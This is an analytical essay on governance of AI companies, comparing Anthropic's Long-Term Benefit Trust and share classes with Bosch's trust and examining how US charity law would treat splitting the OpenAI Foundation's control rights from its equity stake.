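The clearest remedy is to ban people from sitting on both the control body and the company's board. Members of the control body would choose the company's directors but could not choose themselves. But they would learn less about the company, and directors with no link to the control body might resist it. In *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, Parr recommends separate boards but would give the nonprofit only influence over the company, not control. Separate boards don't require giving up control, because a foundation can keep the power to dismiss directors without its own members serving as directors. A looser rule could allow one shared director, as Zeiss does. That director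 could keep the control body informed but could not outvote the board's independent members.

Observers without votes can recover much of the lost information. They hear the same discussions as the directors but do not have to defend the decisions afterwards. They need a guaranteed right to attend and to receive the papers, since a board that dislikes their questions could otherwise stop inviting them. The California memorandum gives Kolter that right as chair of OpenAI's safety committee but does not extend it to Christiano, the second Foundation-only director, so his access to the company's meetings depends on OpenAI's decision to make him an observer.

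A control body could also let people keep both seats but make them abstain when the two bodies' interests conflict. That works when one or two members have a conflict. But if all nine shared directors at OpenAI abstained from a vote on, say, how much help the company owed the Foundation, only two people would be left to decide. Abstention is therefore impractical when most members sit on both bodies.

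Cooling-off periods deal with people who move from one body to the other. A former executive may have to judge a strategy he designed or managers he promoted. Dutch law already counts former directors as insiders in its rules on when a trust office may withhold votes. But a long wait also excludes people who know the company well. A five-year rule would have kept Lars Rebien Sørensen, who ran Novo Nordisk until 2016, from chairing its foundation until 2021. The same rule would have allowed Christiano to join OpenAI's Foundation, because he left the company in 2021.

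Separate lawyers are the easiest protection to introduce, since nobody has to give up a seat. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. If the same lawyers advised both boards, the Foundation would have to ask the company's lawyers how far its powers went or whether the company had broken an agreement. The Foundation's board has had separate advice before, from independent financial advisers on the 2025 restructuring. Lawyers who worked only for the Foundation could also take over the annual training from the company's compliance officer.

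## Anthropic's trust compared with Bosch's

Nobody sits on both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic's controllers are therefore more separate from its managers than OpenAI's or Bosch's are. At Bosch, half the partners in the trust were also on the supervisory board in 2011. Anthropic's trust owns none of the company's capital, while Bosch's owns a very small share. Anthropic's trust is still weaker than Bosch's, because its main power is to choose directors and the company's founders and employees can apparently overrule it.

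### A trust for a purpose

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as an independent body of five people who would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's lasting good. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take the trustees to court, as a child could if trustees let a house they held for the child decay.

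Because this form has no beneficiary waiting for a dividend, the trustees avoid the difficulty faced by a charity that depends on income from the company it controls. But there is also no beneficiary to complain if the trustees do nothing.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Two of them are partners at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm also named on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 filing. Advising the company on both matters is not a conflict of interest, but trustees who wanted advice on the extent of their powers would need a different firm.

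The trust's power grew while the company was still private. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders control of most of the other votes. The S-1 followed on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

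### The trustees

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is a former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Richard Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs joined in October. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. These details come from Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

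Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. They appoint new trustees by majority vote, much as Bosch's partners choose their successors. With four trustees in office, three can decide who joins the trust, which elects most of the board of a company worth about $1.5 trillion.

The company has no vote on who becomes a trustee, but it can comment. Zinner reports that the trustees must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment, and Anthropic has described new trustees as chosen in consultation with the company. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on that committee. So one of the executives whom the trust is meant to hold to the mission learns the names of future trustees before they take office. She can't veto them, but her objection might influence the four trustees, who have demanding jobs elsewhere.

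Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, normally requires a nominating committee of independent directors. It exempts companies that have a controlling holder, and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the independent trust's power over the board. This exemption allows an executive to sit on the committee.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The "general vote" in the table covers matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

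| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other shareholders | one per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and a charitable fund | none, except where the law requires | same as Class A |
| F | a company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | a few specified matters | none |
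| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |

The trust fills four board seats through Class T but has no say in the general vote. The founders' company, which holds 50.1 percent of that vote through Class F, cannot help choose who fills the trust's seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding these two kinds of power together as if they were shares of one vote.

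Class N is the non-voting share from the first of the five devices described earlier. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent of the company and Google's at 13.4 percent, before the last shares sold slightly diluted them. Neither can vote those shares on general matters. This restriction generally ends when an unaffiliated buyer acquires the stock, because it then becomes Class A.

Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock. A rival therefore cannot gain these votes by hiring their holders.

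Rijo also found a smaller version of the Bosch arrangement among the exhibits. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given their votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, through proxies they cannot revoke. The charities keep the economic rights, as the Robert Bosch Stiftung does. At Bosch, however, the votes went to a separate body of ten people rather than to the person running the company.

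### The founders' share

Class F looks more like Bosch's trust than Class T does. It carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues, and pays its holder nothing.

The resemblance ends with its owners, because each co-founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price and the same say over Class F. Reinhard Mohn similarly gave most of his capital in Bertelsmann to a charity and kept the votes.

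The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) writes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

A majority of the founders who remain in the group decides how to cast the Class F votes. If there is no majority, the votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders have the most influence when the founders are deadlocked. For example, if Class A then divides 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, Class F does too, and the result is the same as if Class F did not exist.

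Class F lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, its voting power does not shrink when founders leave, so fewer of them are needed to direct it. Four founders make a majority of the group today, but if only three remained, two could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

Once the Class F shares are gone, the board will have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Anyone who bought up the Class A shares would need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors those shares elect, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on.

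Founders of technology companies often keep control in a similar way. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class fell 2.4 points short. This is weak evidence against the view that separating votes from capital hurts investors, because the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping the votes.

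### What the trust can decide

In the earlier example, a council with a special share controlled the board, while the investors controlled the shareholders' meeting. Anthropic's trust is in the same position as the council, except that the founders control the shareholders' meeting instead of the investors.

If a rival offered to buy Anthropic in a merger, Delaware law would require approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's four directors could refuse to support the deal, and the founders could vote it down, so neither group could sell the company without the other. With 93 percent of the votes, Bosch's trust could decide on a sale by itself.

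The trust's influence over the business is indirect. According to Popular AI, the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives decide when to release a model, the board supervises the executives, and the trustees choose most of the board. A trustee who thought a release reckless could advise against it. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace those they had elected, but the model might be released before they found new ones.

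Anthropic's charter, its founding document, gives the trust some warning of drastic steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the version in force before the listing required the company to notify the trustees before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. An earlier charter required five calendar days' notice of a sale of half the voting power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on that earlier charter, suggests that the duty to give notice should perhaps start at 2 percent. Five days might be enough for the trustees to call the directors they had appointed and ask them to object.

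Zinner reports that the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. It can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

### Who can overrule the trust

Since the trust began, stockholders have been able to change it without the trustees' consent. The 2023 rules that Morley and colleagues described required a supermajority, whose size was to rise as the trust gained power over the board. Anthropic sometimes called the trust an experiment, and it had some reason to want a way out if the experiment failed.

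The exit also meant that investors could abolish the body designed to resist them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written while the terms were secret, objects that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that ranks Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. Fortune named as the key difference between the two that a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's arrangement.

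Read alone, the charter would have made the trust look much safer. According to the commentary on the earlier version, Class T lasts forever unless the trust converts it, and the company cannot disempower its holder in the meantime. The version that loops examined in October 2026 also required the trust's consent to a conversion, along with a supermajority of several other classes, and gave shareholders no way to override the trustees.

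These findings are compatible, because the charter protects the share while the trust agreement governs the people who hold it. Anyone who can rewrite the agreement could change the trustees or their powers without changing the share. So loops inferred that any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the agreement, which outsiders could not read at the time. Anthropic published the trust agreement less than three weeks later as Exhibit 99.1 to the S-1, with the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2.

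Mowshowitz, who reviewed the S-1 at length, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". On his reading, the founders' 50.1 percent is not enough by itself, but they do not need outside investors' support. The employees would presumably act through Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. If that is right, the listing made the trust safer from Amazon, Google and public shareholders, but the founders and employees can still overrule it together.

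Founders who wanted to remove a troublesome trust would need employees' support, which is a real obstacle. The researchers who build the models could refuse, and some of them may know more than the trustees about the danger in question.

But founders and employees also own ordinary shares. Suppose the trust installed directors who withdrew a dangerous product, and the share price fell by a quarter. Each founder would lose about $5 billion on paper, and employees with shares would lose too, but the trustees would lose nothing. The people able to overrule the trustees would be those who had just lost money because of their decision. At Bosch, the charity would bear most of such a loss, but it has no votes and so can't overrule the trust.

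Anthropic has also provided for the loss of Class T. According to KSL, if the share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, the new holder would choose those directors.

Some of the trust's workings are still private. When loops wrote about the trust, it had no duty to make public filings of its own. The trust also seemed to be a party to a "Voting Agreement" that loops identified, which might have bound its choice of directors. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. The Voting Agreement may have ended with the listing, as agreements among a private company's shareholders often do.

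### The two trusts side by side

| | Bosch's trust | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 93% of shareholder votes | elects four of seven directors, no general vote |
| Capital | 0.01% (2011) | none |
| Who receives the profits | mainly a charity | investors, founders and staff, with a small part for a charitable fund |
| Purpose | keep Bosch in business and independent | responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
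| Choice of members | partners, by majority vote | trustees, by majority vote, after notice to a board committee |
| Overlap with the company | five of ten partners on the supervisory board (2011) | none among the present trustees |
| Who can undo it | nobody without the trust's own votes | founders together with employees, as Mowshowitz reads the S-1 |
| Record | in control since the 1960s, including the recent job cuts | has appointed directors since 2024 |

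Bosch's founder wanted one body to keep the company safe, and his executors gave it nearly every vote. Anthropic divides the same power between the trust and the founders. This makes it harder for a small group to misuse the company, because the trust can replace most directors and the founders can block whatever needs a shareholder vote. It also means the trustees cannot protect the mission alone. For example, they would need the founders' votes to amend the charter to strengthen their own position.

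The difference in purpose also makes the job harder for Anthropic's trustees. Bosch's partners do their duty when Bosch prospers, so a fall in its operating margin to 2 percent clearly showed that something had to change. Anthropic's trustees may have to act even when the company's financial results are excellent.

Anthropic's closest counterpart to the Robert Bosch Stiftung is its Public Benefit Fund, which holds Class N shares that give it an economic stake but no votes. Lichtenberg gives that stake as 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, while Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, puts it at 6.5 percent after the listing. Both figures are far below the 94 percent of Bosch that the Stiftung owns. When Anthropic's directors give up revenue for safety, most of the loss falls on people who invested to make money, whereas the main loser when Bosch's trust holds back a dividend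 is a charity that works closely with the company.

Anthropic expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future, so those investors depend entirely on the share price. They can sell whenever they like, but Bosch's charity in practice cannot. Some also have influence that does not come from votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and a company that slowed down for safety might miss them. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

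The trustees' record consists mostly of appointments. They chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's announcement of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, did not mention the trust, but loops worked out by elimination that he holds one of its seats. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust's appointees sit on the part of the board most important to its mission.

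The trustees also write a closing commentary in the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year. Bosch's partners offer less, since they deliberate in private. No trustee is known to have publicly opposed the company. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, praised the leadership's commitment to safety when he left the trust. His praise could equally mean that the company needed no correcting or that the trust was reluctant to correct it.

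Until October 2026 the trust had also hardly used its right to appoint a majority of the board. Narasimhan became its fourth director in April, but Jay Kreps, one of the other three, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote if the two sides had disagreed about a risky model.

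## Whether US charity law would let the OpenAI Foundation split its votes from its stake

The OpenAI Foundation has both votes and economic rights in OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's trust, which never owned part of Anthropic. The Foundation's Class N stock lets it appoint the company's directors, and its ordinary stock carries its economic stake, which was 26 percent of the company in October 2025. A split like Bosch's would need no new class of shares, because the Foundation could give up one security and keep the other.

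The OpenAI Foundation could transfer its Class N shares to a new body with no economic rights, transfer its stake to a separate grantmaking charity, or keep the Class N shares and sell the stake. But the Foundation is a charity, and a charity cannot dispose of its property as freely as a family can. No court has ruled on any of these transfers at OpenAI, so the answer depends partly on settled rules and partly on arguments about how they apply to a very unusual asset.

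### What comes with Class N

The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI attaches control to the stock. As long as the Foundation holds Class N, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
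- issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for harm.

The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up Class N. However, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in Class N's rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period, which starts once the Foundation has disclosed all the material facts, gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court but no power to veto the decision.

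The company's charter broadly matches the memorandum. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a provision that gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections if it continues to own one share of Class N. That majority is enough to fill every seat, however many ordinary shares the company issues. But the wording may give the votes only to the Foundation, not to whoever holds the share. Bumble's shares similarly carry ten votes only when certain holders own them.

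In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had not amended the charter since the restructuring. A stock market listing could lead to amendments. OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a listing in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), and The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) reported that it was leaning towards 2027. Because the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot check what would happen to Class N, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that Class N's powers will survive.

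Some of the Foundation's powers do not come from Class N at all.

| Right | Source |
|---|---|
| Appoint directors and approve major changes | Class N stock |
| Halt the release of a model | contract between the company and the Foundation |
| Receive free staff and services | a separate contract with the company |
| Receive dividends and sale proceeds | ordinary stock |
| Receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold | warrant |

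### What charity law settles

A charity's directors must use its property for its stated purpose. OpenAI's articles define that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the articles as excluding "the private gain of any person". In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a family foundation's exchange of shares, Delaware's Supreme Court held a charity's directors to much the same standards as company directors. Courts seldom second-guess informed directors who have no personal interest in a decision, but they closely examine whether a deal with insiders is fair.

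Attorneys general enforce these duties, because members of the public normally cannot sue. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California also supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets there. OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, registered with California (OpenAI, 2017).

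Federal tax law bars a charity from serving private interests more than incidentally, and it penalizes insiders who get too good a deal from the charity. If an insider paid the Foundation $1 billion for something worth $3 billion, he would owe a tax of $500 million, and another $4 billion if he did not return the $2 billion excess.

Under these rules a charity can sell property to anyone at a fair price, or give it to another charity that will use it for the same purpose. A gift to anyone else is hard to defend unless the recipient has to use the property for the charitable purpose.

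### What control of OpenAI is worth

If the Foundation sold Class N, it would need a fair price, and there is no agreed way to calculate one. An appraiser could compare the prices of voting and non-voting shares in other companies, or look at the premium that bidders pay in takeovers. For a company worth $800 billion, each percentage point of premium is $8 billion. But both methods measure what control is worth to someone who wants to profit from it, so a buyer who had to put the mission first would pay less. The Foundation should least want to sell to a buyer who planned to use Class N's approval rights to adopt a more profitable mission, but that buyer would pay more.

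The restructuring did not put a price on control either. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the stake then reportedly under discussion was worth about $30 billion. The nonprofit ended up with a stake worth about $130 billion and did not have to give up control to get it. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but that price covered both its economic rights and its power over the company.

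Fried and Reiter describe how OpenAI dropped its first plan after talks with the offices of the two attorneys general, who then insisted that the nonprofit remain in control. This is the best evidence of how the two states would react to a transfer of Class N, but it is limited. The abandoned plan would have left the charity with money and no control, and the states have not had to consider a plan that moved control to another body with the same mission.

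### Hershey: a state that defended a charity's control

In 2002 Pennsylvania stopped a charity from selling control of a company even at a high price. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which pays for a school for children from poor families, owned about 31 percent of the chocolate maker Hershey and had 77 percent of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey, and its trustees wanted to diversify. When news of a possible sale broke in July, Hershey's share price rose by about a quarter. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley later offered roughly $12.5 billion for the whole company.

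Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to intervene because a sale could harm the town of Hershey. In early September a judge temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale, and an appeals court upheld the order. The trustees dropped the sale about two weeks after the judge's decision, so no court finally ruled on Fisher's objection. The state legislature then passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the community and notify the attorney general before giving up control.

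In a study cited by Fried and Reiter, Klick and Sitkoff estimated that the order blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself. Fried and Reiter explain that the trustees' sole duty is to keep money flowing to the trust and its beneficiaries. Fisher was therefore defending the charity's control at the expense of the children it served.

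An attorney general would have a stronger case against a sale of Class N, because the OpenAI Foundation uses its control to pursue its mission directly. But Hershey is a weaker precedent against a transfer that kept control with a charity. Hershey mainly shows that a state can stop a deal within weeks, before the law is settled.

### Patagonia and the federal limit on business holdings

The nearest American model for the split itself is the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, whose arrangement is close to Bosch's. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2 percent of the total, to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98 percent, which carry no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on climate change and conservation. Holdfast receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest, which the company expected to be around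 $100 million a year.

Holdfast is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3). Holdfast can therefore lobby much more freely than a charity and can support political candidates, but its status meant that the Chouinards received no income tax deduction for their gift. A 501(c)(3) charity funded by one family would normally be a private foundation, and federal law would probably have stopped it from keeping so much of a company that people close to the family controlled.

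US charity law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders together to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, or 35 percent if unrelated people control the company. Votes are measured by their power to elect directors. In an example from the federal regulations, a class of stock that elects three of eight directors carries 37.5 percent of the votes, so a foundation with a fifth of that class has 7.5 percent. Class N, with a majority of the votes, would be far above the limit. A foundation over the limit owes a tax of 10 percent of the excess, and eventually 200 percent if it keeps the shares. The limit does not apply to public charities. *Not For Private Gain* implies that the OpenAI Foundation is one by contrasting the Foundation's spending with the 5 percent a year that a private foundation must pay out. But a charity of this kind usually has to get about a third of its support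 from the public, or at least a tenth if other facts are in its favour. Interest and dividends lower the public share, so the Foundation's status could change.

The Chouinards could choose who received Patagonia's shares because the shares belonged to them. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so it could not give its shares to a body like Holdfast to spend on elections. Patagonia also has no outside investors, as Fried and Reiter point out, so nobody with money at risk could object to the new controller.

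### Moving the votes to a new body

Transferring the Class N shares would give OpenAI a body similar to Anthropic's trust, except that it could appoint every director rather than a majority. The Foundation's board would first have to conclude that giving up control served the mission. It could reason that people with no stake in the company would judge a dangerous product more honestly. But the Foundation already has a legal duty to the mission, and it could not take the votes back if the new body proved timid or incompetent. A court would probably respect an informed decision by independent directors. It might examine this one more closely, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be changing who controls the company.

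The most difficult legal problem is choosing who would receive the votes. A purpose trust like Anthropic's would not be a charity, and with no economic rights it would have no obvious way to pay a fair price for control. The Foundation could argue that it need not charge anything if the trust's terms bind the trust to the Foundation's mission. The argument is reasonable, but no court has accepted it for an asset like this. Supervision would also be weaker, because an attorney general has no automatic role unless a trust's purpose is charitable, though the trust's founding document or a court can appoint someone to enforce it.

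A new charity with OpenAI's mission would avoid both difficulties. It could receive Class N free of charge, and the attorneys general could supervise it. But a charity with one asset and few donors would probably be a private foundation, and Class N would put it over the federal limit. It could generally escape the limit by becoming a "supporting organisation" of an established public charity that appointed most of its board or shared its leaders. If the established charity were the OpenAI Foundation, the people with the economic stake would still control the votes, while if it were another charity, that charity's board would end up controlling OpenAI.

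The Foundation would almost certainly have to notify California 21 days before transferring its votes, although the memorandum does not define a "change of control". If the charter gives the votes only to the Foundation, OpenAI would have to amend it before a new holder could use them. The private benefit rule would also apply to the people involved. Investors gain if a lax body replaces a strict one, so the Foundation would be unwise to let investors or the company's managers choose the new trustees.

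Even a lawful transfer would leave gaps in the state's oversight. The memorandum requires the Foundation's approval for major changes only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and the Foundation has to notify the state only of its own consent. The new holder could approve a different mission for the company without notifying the state, unless the attorney general obtained a new agreement before the transfer.

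The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would also keep the power to stop a dangerous model. After the transfer, the Foundation, which would still own a quarter of the company, could therefore halt a release even though a body with no stake chose the directors. To move the committee's power as well, OpenAI would have to renegotiate the memorandum, which requires the committee to belong to the Foundation.

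### Moving the stake to a grant-making charity

The Foundation could instead keep its Class N shares and give its ordinary shares to a second charity, which would take over the grants. As at Bosch, one body would hold the votes and another the capital, but here the new body would be the one with the capital. The safety committee, the contracts and the terms agreed with the attorneys general would stay in place, and both organizations would be charities under state supervision.

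Control would not change hands, so nobody would have to price it. The Foundation could give the shares away if the recipient had the same purpose or had to spend the money on that purpose. A general medical charity might not qualify without such a restriction, even though curing diseases is among the Foundation's current programmes. The directors would also have to explain why giving away almost all of the Foundation's wealth served its mission.

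Splitting the Foundation's votes from its stake would contradict OpenAI's earlier case for the structure. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California that keeping the company under the nonprofit's direction would ensure that charitable funding was "prioritized, sustained, and commensurate with" the company's revenues and profits. The small dividends that Bosch's charity receives support the worry that a charity without voting control would get too little money. But a second charity holding OpenAI shares would be in a better position than Bosch's, because after a listing it could sell shares when it needed money.

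The memorandum's notice requirement does not mention transfers of ordinary shares, but the state's general power over charitable property still applies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's shares at about $140 billion at the end of 2025, not counting its rights to further shares. A charity that gave away that much without consulting the state would risk a lawsuit.

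The federal limit should not stop the second charity from holding the shares, even if it became a private foundation. If Class N has just over half the votes in director elections, 26 percent of the ordinary stock carries less than 13 percent of the votes. That is within the 20 percent limit as long as the charity's insiders hold few shares. To complete the split, the charity could give up its votes, as Bosch's charity did.

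The limit is a greater danger to the Foundation, which would keep Class N but have little income. Suppose it kept enough money to earn $10 million a year in interest and dividends, roughly the cost of an expert staff. To draw a third of its support from the public, it would need another $5 million a year in qualifying donations. The second charity could supply them if it were a public charity, but the Foundation would then be overseeing OpenAI while again depending on a body whose wealth rose and fell with OpenAI's shares. If the Foundation failed the test and became a private foundation, it could eventually have to give up the votes that the transfer was meant to protect.

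### Selling the stake and keeping Class N

The simplest route, which needs no new body, is for the Foundation to sell its stake and keep control of the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), written with Orson Aguilar, argues that the Foundation can do this at any time. Both writers belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups. They present this as a risk that investors should know about, and they want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose it.

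They are right about control, because the Foundation's power to appoint directors depends on its Class N shares, and neither the memorandum nor the charter provisions that Fried and Reiter cite require it to also own ordinary shares. The 21-day notice does not cover an ordinary sale either. Both attorneys general would keep their authority over the Foundation, and Bracy reports that California has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

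The Foundation cannot always sell when it wants, though. While OpenAI is private, the Foundation needs a private buyer or a place in an organised sale, such as the tender offer that Axios reported the company was preparing. After a listing, the banks that manage it usually bar large holders from selling for several months. Securities law then limits how much a controlling holder can sell without registering the shares. Every three months, it can sell up to 1 percent of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At 1 percent a quarter, a 26 percent stake would take six and a half years to sell. Registered offerings would be faster, but a very large one could push down the price.

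Charity law favours a sale more than it hinders one. Delaware and California both require charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances justify concentration. Hershey's trustees wanted to sell in order to diversify, but they would have lost their votes along with their shares. The OpenAI Foundation would keep its votes, so an attorney general could not object that the charity was losing control. A market price would also settle most questions about fair value, provided the Foundation did not sell cheaply to insiders.

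The directors would have to defend their timing, since a charity that sold early could miss a large rise in value. OpenAI says its present structure directly links the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value, and a sale would end that link for the shares sold. Directors who took independent advice and had no personal interest in the sale would probably be safe from a lawsuit even if the price later rose sharply.

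Federal tax status could cause more trouble than state law. Gains from selling shares do not count in the public support test, but income from the reinvested money does. If the Foundation put $100 billion into bonds paying 4 percent, it would earn $4 billion a year and need about $2 billion in public support to meet the test's one-third threshold, or about $440 million to meet the one-tenth threshold. It could reduce the problem by spending the proceeds quickly or buying investments that pay little income. Otherwise it might become a private foundation and have to give up Class N.

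A sale would also slightly weaken the Foundation's control over the board. The charter lets other shareholders remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Fried and Reiter read this as two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not hold, while Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's shares in the total. The table uses October 2025 ownership figures to show how many of every 100 ordinary shares would have to support a removal that the Foundation opposed.

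| | Foundation's shares excluded | Foundation's shares counted |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation keeps its 26 shares | 50 of the other 74 | 67 of the other 74 |
| Foundation has sold them all | 67 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

If the Foundation's shares count, selling them would make removal much easier, because opponents would no longer need nine-tenths of everyone else's shares. If they do not count, the main effect of a sale would be that Microsoft lost its ability to block a removal. It held 27 of the 74 outside shares, so nobody could reach two-thirds without it. After a sale, the other shareholders could reach two-thirds without Microsoft, although nearly all of them would have to agree. On either reading, the Foundation could immediately appoint a replacement of its choice, which is why Fried and Reiter think the removal power has little practical effect.

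## Whether a split would free an AI overseer from the company's valuation

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion. According to EconoTimes, this consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, a small fraction of the value of its holding. Its safety committee is supposed to stop the same company from releasing a dangerous model. Any of the legal routes described earlier would separate the holding from the votes, but the split might not change how the vote-holders decide.

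### What a delay would cost

If the committee held back a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent, a body that held only votes would lose no money. The Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion, roughly 340 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. Its warrant for extra shares, which pays out only if OpenAI's value rises far enough, would probably lose more than a tenth of its value.

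The 10 percent is an assumption, but talk of slower AI development has moved share prices by that much. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported on 12 September that both chief executives wanted a slower pace and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Two days later, shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor that was borrowing to put more money into OpenAI, fell by as much as 13 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). SoftBank's fall is only a rough guide, because the company uses borrowed money and other AI stocks fell too. One postponed model would presumably alarm investors less than a slowdown across the industry.

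The Foundation would bear only part of the loss. The table uses the Foundation's year-end valuation and the October 2025 ownership shares reported in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Loss if the value falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $14.0bn |
| Microsoft | 27% | $14.6bn |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $25.3bn |
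| A body with votes only | none | none |

A split would not reduce the total loss of about $54 billion, because the charity that took over the Foundation's shares would lose the $14 billion and everyone else would lose as much as before. The overseer would have less reason to avoid causing the loss, but all of it would now fall on others.

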